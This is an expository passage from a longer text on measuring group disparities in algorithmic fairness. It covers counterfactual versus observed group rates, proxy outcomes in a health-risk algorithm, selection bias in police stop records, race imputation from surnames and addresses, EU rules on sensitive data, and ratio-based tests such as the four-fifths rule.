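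The observed rate for group k is

$$Y_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i} n_k^{(i)}\, Y_k^{(i)},$$

where n_k⁽ⁱ⁾ is the number of students from group k at school i, n_k is their total across all schools, and Y_k⁽ⁱ⁾ is the share of them at school i who took the exam. Multiplied out, this is the number of exam-takers in group k divided by the number of students in group k.

The observed rate has no term containing r′. It uses race only as a subscript to identify whose exams to count, whereas the formula for privilege treats race as an input that the modeller can change.

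Suppose a school has 80 Black and 20 White students, and 20 of the Black students and 7 of the White students took the exam. The group rates are 25 and 35 percent, and the school's overall rate is 27 percent. If the composition were reversed and each group kept its rate, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 35 = 33 percent, so with no new teachers the school's counterfactual privilege is 27 − 33 = −6 percentage points. We can find the group rates by counting students, but to get the 33 percent we have to assume that a mostly White version of this school would have the same courses and staff and the same rate within each group.

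It is also unclear what changing a school's racial composition would involve. A city can redraw the school's catchment area, but that brings in different children, so the comparison would show little about how the school system treats the current ones. If we instead imagine the same children being of other races, we face the same difficulties as when we ask counterfactual questions about one person's race.

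| What the calculation needs | Counterfactual privilege | Observed group rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for sorting people into groups | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes recorded separately for each group | No, school totals are enough | Yes |
| A model of how racial composition affects the outcome | Yes | No |
| Modularity: composition can change while the model's other rules stay the same | Yes | No |

The second row lists a real drawback. Bynum and colleagues had to assemble a new dataset because the original example used only each school's overall exam rate.

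Even an accurate causal diagram may not be enough to calculate a counterfactual quantity. Suppose half the people in each of two groups own their homes, and a lender approves owners and refuses everyone else. In one world, each person would have had the same housing in either group. In another, each owner would have been a renter in the other group, and each renter an owner. Both worlds have the same data and the same causal diagram, with an arrow from group to home ownership. Yet the lender's rule is counterfactually fair in the first world and counterfactually unfair to every applicant in the second. In both worlds, the observed approval rate is 50 percent for each group.

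Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, address this problem by calculating a range instead of a single number. Their method finds the diagrams compatible with the data, discards those that contradict what is already known about the subject, and samples the values the counterfactual quantity could take under the rest. For a homeowner in the invented case, the range would run from no loss in the chance of approval to a loss of 100 percentage points.

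### What separate measurement still assumes

Someone still has to define the groups and record who belongs to each, and those choices affect which gaps can appear. The outcome being measured may also affect which group a person is recorded in. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) cites research suggesting that people who lose a job or go to prison may describe themselves as darker in later surveys.

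Calling a gap unfair requires a moral premise. Bynum and colleagues include this premise in their definition of impact remediation, which means choosing interventions to reduce a directly measured disparity. The definition applies only when the outcome is desirable and "we consider this group-level disparity to be unfair". Aiming for equal rates also assumes that the groups want the outcome equally, so that a lower rate reflects less access rather than less interest. The exam rates don't show whether the groups of students are equally interested.

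Choosing the target is also a moral choice. Bynum and colleagues also allow a target under which differences are acceptable once every group is above some minimum. In their data, 40.0 percent of Asian students took the exam, 7.1 points more than White students. That gap is part of the problem if the aim is equality, but not if the aim is for every group to reach a minimum of 30 percent, because both groups are above it. The Black students' rate would still be too low under that minimum.

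The causal model needed to predict what a policy will do to a gap is a model of the policy, not of race. *Measuring Changes in Disparity Gaps* (2022), which applies the idea to health insurance, shows why nobody's race has to change in it. Write μ₁(k) for group k's average outcome with the policy and μ₀(k) for its average without the policy. The effect on group k is τ_k = μ₁(k) − μ₀(k). The gap between White and Black students is γ₁ = μ₁(W) − μ₁(B) with the policy and γ₀ = μ₀(W) − μ₀(B) without it. Rearranging the four averages gives

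$$\gamma_1 - \gamma_0 = \tau_W - \tau_B.$$

Suppose a calculus teacher would raise Black students' exam rate from 25 to 31 percent and White students' rate from 33 to 35 percent. The gap would fall from 8 points to 4, and the change of −4 is the 2-point effect on White students minus the 6-point effect on Black students. Someone who follows Holland in denying that the gap is an effect of race can still accept that the teacher caused the change in the gap.

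The effects of the teacher are counterfactual too, but a city could test them by funding teachers at schools drawn by lottery.

Race also remains in the model that Bynum and colleagues fit to the schools. They predict each group's exam rate from the school's courses and counsellors, with weights that depend on the school's racial composition. To use invented numbers, nearby calculus teaching might raise a group's rate by 2 points at an all-Black school, 6 points at an all-White school, and 4 points at a school that is half Black and half White. Bynum and colleagues call the role of composition "purely associational" and leave interventions on it undefined. So the model can predict a 4-point gain from nearby calculus teaching at schools that are now half White, but it can't predict what an all-Black school would gain if it became half White.

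This seems a legitimate use of a predictor, but the estimated benefit of calculus is right only if schools that offer it are otherwise comparable to schools of similar composition that don't. And if the new teachers attracted different families and so changed the composition, predicting the result would involve a change that the model leaves undefined.

Acting on a measured gap also assumes that last year's results help predict next year's. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2023), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, consider a school deciding which of its students to tutor. The students' test scores depend partly on unrecorded influences, such as family income and encouragement from parents. A student's past result contains information about these influences, which helps predict what tutoring will do for that student if the influences persist, but not if they change a great deal from year to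 year.

They contrast this with using racial categories to decide which future people to treat, before anyone has seen their outcomes. The school is responding to poor results that have already happened. A prediction based on race would instead attribute a group's past results to people who may not share them. The safeguard works only if the school helps the same people it measured.

### Whether a bare rate leaves out what race means

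Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that social practices and beliefs make up a racial or sex group, and they object that fairness research treats such a group as a collection of individuals who share a trait. A partition keeps the collection of individuals but drops the shared trait, so it includes even less of what they think matters. Sorting students by birth month is also a partition, and it would also produce rates and gaps. We can't tell from the calculation why a gap between races is a matter of justice and a gap between students born in March and April usually isn't.

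In the schools study, Bynum and colleagues measure disparity by adding up the absolute differences between every pair of groups, so exchanging the labels "Black" and "White" would leave the total unchanged. A 10-point gap counts the same whichever group is behind. Hanna and colleagues object to fairness criteria that equalise a statistic across groups because these criteria treat groups as interchangeable and ignore the hierarchy between them.

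A group rate, unlike many counterfactuals, includes all the traits that go with belonging to the group. Leavitt describes a French hiring experiment that compared Muslim and Christian applicants who were all of Senegalese origin. This isolated religion, but it left out the people at the centre of the French debate, Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. An employment rate for all French Muslims would include the North Africans, with their actual languages, addresses and family histories. The rate would therefore reflect those traits, which may be part of what being Muslim means in France. But it would not separate them or show which of them employers respond to.

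That explanation has to come from other sources, such as history, law or fieldwork. Hanna and colleagues likewise consider descriptive studies an important tool for identifying patterns of inequality when researchers put them in context. They reject replacing racial categories with race-like groups found by an algorithm, because race has real power even though people constructed it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a stronger argument about how to choose the groups. In their 2023 paper, Bynum and colleagues say that their approach helps whichever grouping of people most needs it as measured by outcomes, "regardless of what the grouping is". But outcomes alone can't select a grouping. Grouping students by whether they took the exam always yields the largest possible gap, 100 points. Choosing race over that grouping, or over birth month, requires a view about which groups society has treated badly.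 Bynum and colleagues give such a view in their 2021 paper, where they justify using race and gender by the reality of structural discrimination. They are relying on a claim about the social meaning of the categories before they calculate any rates.

### Measuring the conditions people live in

Measuring circumstances directly also avoids the counterfactual. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) defines a social determinant as a socially shaped condition of a place, institution or policy that everyone there shares. School funding per pupil qualifies, but a postal code doesn't, because it is only an administrative label and can't itself be improved. If the measure is an average over the people in an area, the area's boundaries must not depend on those people's characteristics. The racial composition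 of a postal area therefore qualifies, but not that of a lending district whose boundaries officials drew by race.

Tang and colleagues argue that drawing arrows from race in a causal diagram cannot replace such measurements. An arrow from race to education may stand for neighbourhood wealth and access to good schools, but the counterfactual that uses it changes race, not the schools, so it doesn't estimate the effect of better schools.

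Their data show how much a group average can hide. Among African American women in California, median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. Some of this difference is expected, because the index ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage. Screening data from one American healthcare system are more persuasive. White women in its poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in its richer areas, although the same guideline applied to both groups. Tang and colleagues suggest transport and access to care as possible reasons but do not claim to have shown the cause.

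They propose *social determinant parity*, a comparison of outcomes across levels of deprivation, access to infrastructure or exposure to a policy. This fits with the proposal by Bynum and colleagues, which already allowed for partitions by neighbourhood, since sorting people by deprivation is also a partition. Comparing people by deprivation can't replace comparing them by race, or the reverse. A comparison of districts won't show whether Black and White patients in the same district receive different care, and a comparison by race alone will miss the White women who were screened late because of where they live.

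### Changing the background instead of race

Other researchers still use counterfactuals but do not change race. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use *backtracking* counterfactuals. They start from a different outcome and work out which background conditions would have led to it, while keeping the person's race and all of the model's rules the same. Because no rule changes, the method does not need modularity.

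In the main example, an employer offers a job to every majority applicant but only to qualified minority applicants. If half of each group is qualified, half of the majority applicants who get offers are unqualified, while all of the minority applicants who get offers are qualified.

The formal criterion uses an *opportunity set* S, the changeable characteristics that represent a person's chances. An asterisk marks the imagined version of a variable, and Ŷ is the decision. Two groups g and g′ have equal opportunity if

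$$P(S^{*} \mid \hat{Y}^{*} = y^{*}, G = g) = P(S^{*} \mid \hat{Y}^{*} = y^{*}, G = g')$$

for every possible decision y*. The employer fails, because the share of qualified people among those with an imagined offer is 50 percent in the majority and 100 percent in the minority. In an example this simple, counting the qualified people among those who actually received offers would give the same two numbers. The causal model is more useful for individuals, such as a rejected applicant who wants to know how large a change would have led to an offer.

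The method requires much more than a group rate does: a full causal model, a decision about which background conditions a person could have changed, and a moral judgement about what belongs in the opportunity set. In a simulation of hiring by age group, one qualification was unevenly distributed between the groups because of age-related circumstances. When Bynum and colleagues counted that qualification as part of opportunity, no prediction rule met the individual version of the criterion, not even random guessing. When they treated the imbalance as acceptable and excluded the qualification, a rule could easily meet the criterion by using neither the qualification nor those circumstances.

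They found the same dependence in data on American law students. With entrance exam scores in the opportunity set, all four predictors they tried failed, including a random one and one built to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Changing the predictor could not help because the scores were unequally distributed between the racial groups.

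## Choosing the outcome, the population and the groups

Comparing group rates requires no causal model of race, but it does require choosing an outcome, a population and a definition of the groups. The outcome determines the numerator of each rate, the population determines the denominator, and the group definitions determine which group each case is counted in. A poor choice can shrink, inflate or reverse a gap even if every record is accurate.

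### When costs stand in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Commercial algorithms help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race.

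The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had each patient's score, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could check whether Black and White patients with the same score turned out alike. If R is the score and Y is what later happened to the patient, the algorithm passes when, at every score,

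$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}].$$

The result depends on which outcome takes the place of Y.

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, all patients | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Average number of active chronic illnesses, all patients | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average number of chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile of the score | 4.8 | 3.8 |

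Black and White patients with the same algorithm score have almost the same costs, but the Black patients are much sicker. The top two rows show the same problem without any algorithm. Black patients' care cost 12 percent more on average, but they had 58 percent more chronic illnesses, so someone who measured only spending would see a small gap and miss most of the difference in health.

Costs are misleading here because patients generate them only by getting care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients costs $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, and some Black patients have less trust in doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor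 accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and 17.7 percent of them were Black. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5 percent. They also trained new algorithms on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. Each algorithm predicted the other targets reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the difference.

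The illness count is also imperfect, because it includes a chronic illness only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates how much sicker they are. Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's judgement, and they showed the same pattern, though only among patients who had been tested.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools.

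The arithmetic behind the problem is general. If the recorded outcome equals the true outcome plus some error, then

$$\text{recorded gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{difference between the groups' average errors}.$$

An error that is the same size in every group cancels out of the gap between them. Arrests, for example, understate crime everywhere. That would not matter for a comparison if police missed the same number of offences per person in each group, but it matters a great deal if they patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily. A stand-in's overall accuracy is therefore less important than whether its error differs between groups, and checking that requires a second measure, as it did at the hospital.

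### Per stop or per encounter

Changing the denominator can reverse a comparison. In the invented city below, an encounter is any time a police officer sees a civilian, including the many times the officer does nothing.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops | 100 | 200 |
| Uses of force | 20 | 25 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 12.5% |
| Force per encounter | 2% | 2.5% |

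Police use force more often against group A per stop and more often against group B per encounter. Suppose that half of group B's stops are for trivial matters, such as jaywalking, that officers ignore in group A, and that 5 of the 25 uses of force happened during those stops. The other 100 stops of group B led to 20 uses of force, the same as in group A. Officers treat both groups alike in serious stops, but group B suffers 5 additional uses of force because officers stop its members for things they ignore in group A. Those extra stops lower group B's rate per stop because few of them end in force.

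Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this weakness is widespread in research on police records, which usually begin only when an officer stops someone. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises because entry into the data depends on the things being studied. They sort encounters by whether the officer would stop anyone, only a minority civilian, only a White civilian, or no one. Stops of minority civilians include the first two kinds of encounter, while stops of White civilians include few or none of the second, so the two sets of stops differ even if the two sets of encounters were alike.

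Let ρ be the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a White civilian in the same circumstances. Knox and colleagues assume that the records include all uses of force, that officers never stop White civilians whom they would have let pass had they been minority civilians, and that the two groups' encounters are otherwise comparable. The effect of race on force among the minority civilians whom police stopped is then

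$$(\text{minority force rate} - \text{White force rate}) + \rho \times \text{White force rate},$$

with both rates calculated per stop. In the invented city, with group B as the minority and ρ = 0.5, this is (12.5 − 20) + 0.5 × 20 = 2.5 points. A comparison that seemed to show officers going easier on group B becomes a small effect in the other direction.

Stop records are compatible with any value of ρ from zero to just below one. Knox and colleagues took plausible values from other research when they reanalysed about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013, and Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's *Corrigendum* concerns the values behind one table of those results. Knox and colleagues' more useful suggestion is to count the encounters, perhaps with traffic cameras. Under their assumptions, adding each group's total encounters to the stop records is enough to estimate the effect of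 race over all encounters. Here that effect is 0.2 × 12.5 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.5 points, the difference between 2.5 and 2 percent.

### Whether records of stops can still be useful

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic for some questions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether prosecutors treat Black and White arrestees differently. Any discrimination in the arrests came before the prosecutor opened the file, so it counts as background. The researcher needs a condition called *subset ignorability*:

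$$Y(z, 1) \perp Z \mid X,\ M = 1.$$

Z is the race the prosecutor perceives, M = 1 restricts the data to people the police arrested, and Y(z, 1) is the charging decision the prosecutor would make if they perceived race z. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, among arrestees with the same recorded details X, knowing the perceived race would not help predict how the prosecutor would have decided under either perception.

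In the invented city, the condition could hold if the records marked each stop as serious or trivial. A researcher would compare the serious stops, find 20 percent in both groups, and correctly conclude that officers treat people alike in such stops. Without that information, the researcher would compare 20 percent with 12.5 percent and conclude that officers favour group B.

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reply that records of police stops rarely contain the details needed for this to work. An officer's suspicion or mood affects the decisions to stop someone and to use force, but officers seldom write it down. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo show that when such a factor is missing and officers also discriminate in whom they stop, subset ignorability holds only if separate biases happen to cancel exactly.

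The two sides are partly discussing different cases. Fewer influences can go unrecorded when a prosecutor sees only a written file that the researcher can also read than when an officer makes both decisions on the street within a few seconds. Gaebler and colleagues also claim only that the condition may hold approximately, and they test how strong a missing factor would have to be to change a result. Showing that the condition cannot hold exactly is therefore less damaging than it sounds, although nobody knows how large the remaining bias is for police force.

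The bias doesn't always make discrimination look smaller. Knox and colleagues assume that stops any officer would make are at least as likely to end in force as discretionary ones. This assumption fails if the officers who make the extra stops of group B are also the most violent in the department. If 40 of the 100 extra stops ended in force instead of 5, group B's rate per stop would be 30 percent, compared with 20 percent for group A, even though officers used force equally often against both groups in the serious stops.

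### Finding a better denominator

Counts of encounters are rare, so researchers look for substitutes. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, show that the ratio of two groups' risks requires less information than the difference between them. It needs only each group's share of encounters:

$$\frac{\text{B's force per encounter}}{\text{A's force per encounter}} = \frac{\text{B's force per stop}}{\text{A's force per stop}} \times \frac{\text{B's stops} / \text{A's stops}}{\text{B's encounters} / \text{A's encounters}}.$$

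For the invented city, this gives 0.625 × 2 = 1.25. The first factor and the ratio of stops both come from police records, so only the ratio of encounters has to come from another source.

Among civilians whom police had stopped in the New York data, Black civilians were 1.29 times as likely as White civilians to experience force. When Zhao and colleagues instead used the population of the New York metropolitan area to approximate encounters, the ratio rose to 13.6. It was 32.3 when they used respondents to a national survey about contact with the police, and 16.7 when they used only the respondents who lived in large metropolitan areas.

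These ratios all describe the same uses of force, so the spread comes from the denominators. None of the outside sources counts encounters. If officers spend more time in Black neighbourhoods, they see each Black resident more often, and a ratio based on residents includes the effect of where the city sends its police. A city council may want that effect included, but it makes the ratio less informative about what happens when an officer and a civilian meet. Zhao and colleagues describe the outside data as crude approximations. For example, the precinct that covers Central Park had 25 recorded residents, and most of the people officers see there live elsewhere.

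Traffic offers a cleaner case because researchers can measure how fast people drive without relying on police records. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, used phone location data from 222,838 Lyft ride-hailing drivers in Florida. The data included drivers whom no officer pulled over, so the denominator didn't depend on police decisions. Compared with White drivers travelling at the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a speeding citation. Lyft drivers may not be typical motorists, however.

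Lending and hiring have hidden early stages too. Mortgage denial rates count only people who applied. If a lender discourages the Black prospects least likely to qualify from applying, its denial rate for Black applicants falls while fewer Black families get loans. The simplest protection is to report each group's numbers at every stage, from enquiry to application to loan, which shows where people drop out. Similar selection affects tests of predictive models, because a bank only learns whether people repay if it lent to them.

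### Who decides which group a person belongs to

A group label can record how people describe themselves or how someone else sees them. The hospital's patients described themselves, and the researchers counted anyone who chose Black as Black but counted people as White only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. A police report may contain only the officer's impression. Gaebler and colleagues use separate symbols for race as perceived by an officer and by a prosecutor, because each can react only to their own perception. Perceived race is therefore the better label for studying how officials treat people. Self-description is usually more practical for studying who gets to see a doctor, and it lets patients correct other people's guesses.

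A stop rate can be wrong when the numerator uses the race that officers record and the denominator uses the race that people report for themselves. Suppose 10,000 residents of a town describe themselves as Black in the census, and police stop 500 of them. Officers record all 500 as Black, along with another 50 people they stop who describe themselves as multiracial. Dividing the 550 recorded stops by the census count of 10,000 gives a stop rate of 5.5 percent, but the rate for residents who describe themselves as Black is 5 percent.

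Broad labels can hide large differences within a group. In the New York schools data, 40 percent of Asian students took the college entrance exam, a higher share than among White students. To use invented numbers, that average could arise if four-fifths of the Asian students came from communities where 45 percent took the exam and one-fifth came from communities where only 20 percent did. Students from the second set of communities would take the exam at a lower rate than the city's Black students, but a table with one row for "Asian" would include them in a group that appears to be doing well.

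The official categories in the United States are changing for this reason among others. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standards for federal statistics, revised them in March 2024. The previous standard, from 1997, asked about Hispanic ethnicity in one question and race in another. The new one has a single question that allows several answers and offers seven main categories:

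- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Asian
- Black or African American
- Hispanic or Latino
- Middle Eastern or North African
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- White

In most cases, it also tells agencies to collect more detailed origins, such as Chinese or Haitian. Agencies had until March 2029 to switch, but in 2025 the office gave them six more months. By the end of that year, it was reviewing the revision.

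A change in racial categories can alter a measured gap even if nobody's circumstances change. The old standard counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. If a survey has 900 people who are White under both standards, with an unemployment rate of 10 percent, and 100 people of Middle Eastern origin, with a rate of 20 percent, the White rate is 11 percent under the old categories and 10 percent under the new ones. Researchers comparing years before and after the change have to put both in the same categories, which is possible only if the newer data are detailed enough to rebuild the old groups.

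### People whom the categories leave out

In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) observes that research on fairness in machine learning usually divides race into Black and White and gender into men and women. The people these categories omit need different solutions. Multiracial people may belong with one of the existing groups for some purposes and form their own group for others. Non-binary people, by definition, should not be merged with either men or women. Leaving such people out of the data simplifies the table but hides any gaps that affect them.

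Gaps can also appear only where two categories cross. The following invented employer received 100 applications from each of four groups.

| Share hired | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White applicants | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An employer can hire Black women far less often than Black men or White women even when separate reports on race and sex show no gap. Researchers who study *intersectionality*, a term introduced by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, hold that the treatment of Black women can differ in kind from that of Black men or White women, so adding a race gap and a sex gap will not describe it.

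Crossing every characteristic with every other soon becomes impractical. Seven racial categories, two sexes, five age bands and a yes-or-no question on disability already make 140 groups, many of them too small for a reliable rate. Wang suggests letting the purpose of the analysis decide which characteristics to cross. Crenshaw's original argument needed only Black and White women and men, while someone checking whether a system complies with the law needs the characteristics that the law protects. This is sensible, but it will miss problems that nobody already suspects.

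Alternatively, an algorithm can search for the groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, using a collection of 223,228 images with unusually full patient records. When they grouped the images by recorded attributes such as age, race and X-ray angle, the model's accuracy ranged from 80 to 94 percent across groups. A clustering algorithm then sorted the test images into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and image features extracted by another AI model. Accuracy across these groups ranged from 61 to 92 percent.

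Part of that wider range comes from the method. The clustering used the model's own labels, and sorting cases partly by those labels tends to group some of its mistakes together. In the group with 61 percent accuracy, for example, the model had labelled nearly every heart as enlarged. Other groups are more informative, since several consisted mostly of images taken from a particular angle, and pacemakers were a defining feature of one of the worst. Some groups could not be explained. Two with similar descriptions differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts that the model correctly identified.

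The search is therefore best used to suggest possible problems for a doctor to investigate. Most of the groups it found had little to do with race, but race is still worth recording because the model was less accurate for Black patients than for patients overall. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4 percent of the medical AI devices approved in the United States. For the rest, people outside the manufacturer cannot calculate how accuracy differs by race.

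### Guessing race from a name and an address

Records often include a person's outcome but not their group. American lenders must ask mortgage applicants about their race, but the law forbids them to ask people applying for credit cards, car loans or student loans. When race is missing, regulators and health researchers use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

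1. Look up the surname in a census table. Suppose 40 percent of people with this surname are Black and 60 percent are White.
2. Look up the neighbourhood. Suppose 0.02 percent of the country's Black population and 0.01 percent of its White population live there.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group. This gives 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 for Black and 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 for White.
4. Divide each product by their sum. The probability that the person is Black is 0.8 / 1.4, or 57 percent.

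The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. It also relies on residential segregation. Wang notes that American neighbourhoods often divide by race but not by gender, so an address would be useless for guessing a person's sex.

The researcher can then assign each person to the more likely group, or count this person as 0.57 of a Black applicant and 0.43 of a White one. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the method in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. The paper also shows that neither way of using the probabilities can generally recover the true gap.

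An address used to guess someone's race may also be related to the outcome. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods, with files that contain addresses and decisions but not race.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants (unknown to the lender) | 80 | 20 |
| White applicants (unknown to the lender) | 20 | 80 |
| Applications approved | 50 | 80 |

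Suppose the lender approves Black and White applicants at the same rate within each neighbourhood. The true approval rates are then 56 percent for Black applicants (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80) and 74 percent for White applicants, a gap of 18 points. A researcher who assigns each applicant the more likely race for their neighbourhood counts everyone in Northside as Black and everyone in Southside as White, and reports a gap of 30 points. Studies of mortgages, where applicants' true race is known, have found that guessing race tends to overstate gaps in this way.

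Counting people as fractions gives the correct 18 points here, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. If it approved White applicants more often than Black applicants in the same neighbourhood, the fractions would still give 18, because the method uses only each neighbourhood's total. It would miss the differences in treatment that a regulator most wants to find.

Kallus and colleagues propose reporting the whole range of gaps that the data allow. For a neighbourhood or other category z, let p be the share of applications approved and q the share of applicants who are Black. The share of all applicants there who are both Black and approved must lie between

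$$\max(0,\ p + q - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p,\ q).$$

In Northside, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8. Between 30 and 50 of the approvals there went to Black applicants, because the lender approved 50 applicants and only 20 applicants were White. In Southside, between 0 and 20 approvals went to Black applicants. Across both areas, the lender therefore approved between 30 and 70 of the 100 Black applicants and between 60 and 100 of the 100 White applicants. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 70 points in favour of White applicants to 10 points in favour of Black applicants.

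That range is too wide to settle much, but the addresses alone don't justify a narrower one. Better proxies would narrow it. If Northside's applicants were 98 percent Black and Southside's 98 percent White, the same approvals would imply a gap between 26 and 34 points, and the researcher could be sure that a gap existed. The researcher can also narrow the range by making further assumptions, for example that approval rates change only gradually between similar areas, or by asking a random sample of applicants to state their race, where the law allows it.

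### The risks and rules of recording group data

Recording people's race, religion or sexual orientation can harm them. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it plan their forced removal. A lender that holds racial data could use it to discriminate, and a leak could out a gay employee to his family. Kallus and colleagues note that patients and members of health plans are often reluctant to disclose their race because they fear discrimination. Those with the most reason to fear it may be the most likely to leave the question blank, which would add another source of selection bias.

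Not recording the data also carries a risk, because disparities can go undetected. The hospital algorithm did not use race, but nobody could have discovered its effect on Black patients without the hospital's records of who was Black. A common compromise is to keep group labels apart from the files decision-makers see and let only a separate team link the two to calculate the rates.

European law now takes roughly that approach for AI. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so a company can compare outcomes for men and women much more easily than for ethnic groups. The AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias, originally for providers of high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. The Digital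 Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, extended the exception to organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems and models.

An organisation may process sensitive data to correct bias only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must limit access and reuse, may not pass the data to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These rules also cover ethnicity guessed from surnames, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic are themselves sensitive.

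The exception allows organisations to use sensitive data but does not provide it. France, for example, does not ask about race in its census, so a French company would have no official neighbourhood figures on race to base even a rough guess on. It would have to ask people directly, and they could decline to answer.

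## Calculating the gap and its uncertainty

After choosing the outcome, the population and the groups, researchers calculate a rate for each group. They can use several formulas to turn those rates into a gap, and the choice of formula can affect whether the gap seems large or seems to be growing. If the rates come from only a few dozen people, chance alone can produce a gap.

### Differences, ratios and shortfalls

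The absolute gap between groups A and B is the difference between their rates, and the relative gap is the ratio:

$$D = p_A - p_B, \qquad R = \frac{p_B}{p_A}.$$

Suppose a lender approves 90 percent of applicants from group A and 80 percent from group B.

| Outcome counted | Group A | Group B | Size of difference | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 |
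| Denied | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.00 |

The difference is 10 points whether one counts approvals or denials, but the ratio changes a great deal. Group B is approved almost as often as group A but denied twice as often.

The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring, uses only the ratio between groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations, in the edition cited here (EEOC, 2024), treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The lender's ratio is 0.89, above the 0.80 threshold, so it would not count as evidence of adverse impact under the rule. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the rule was never a legal test of discrimination, although some developers of algorithms use it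 as one. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the commission approved the withdrawal of the underlying guidelines in December 2026.

The ratio also depends on how selective the process is. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer that hires 2 percent of White applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants fails the rule, with a ratio of 0.75. An employer that hires 90 percent and 73 percent passes, with a ratio of 0.81. If each employer had 1,000 Black applicants, hiring them at the White rate would mean 5 more hires at the first employer and 170 more at the second.

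The same thing happens in health data. Kirkby, Antiporta and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, compared one-year-olds in 92 low- and middle-income countries. In the median country, the urban rate of full vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis was 1.03 times the rural rate, which looks like near equality. But the share of children with no dose at all was only 0.76 times as high in towns as in the countryside. (These outcomes are not exact opposites, because some children had one or two of the three doses.)

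A gap can also be a distance from a standard instead of from another group. If m is the lowest acceptable rate, group k's shortfall is

$$S_k = \max(0,\ m - p_k).$$

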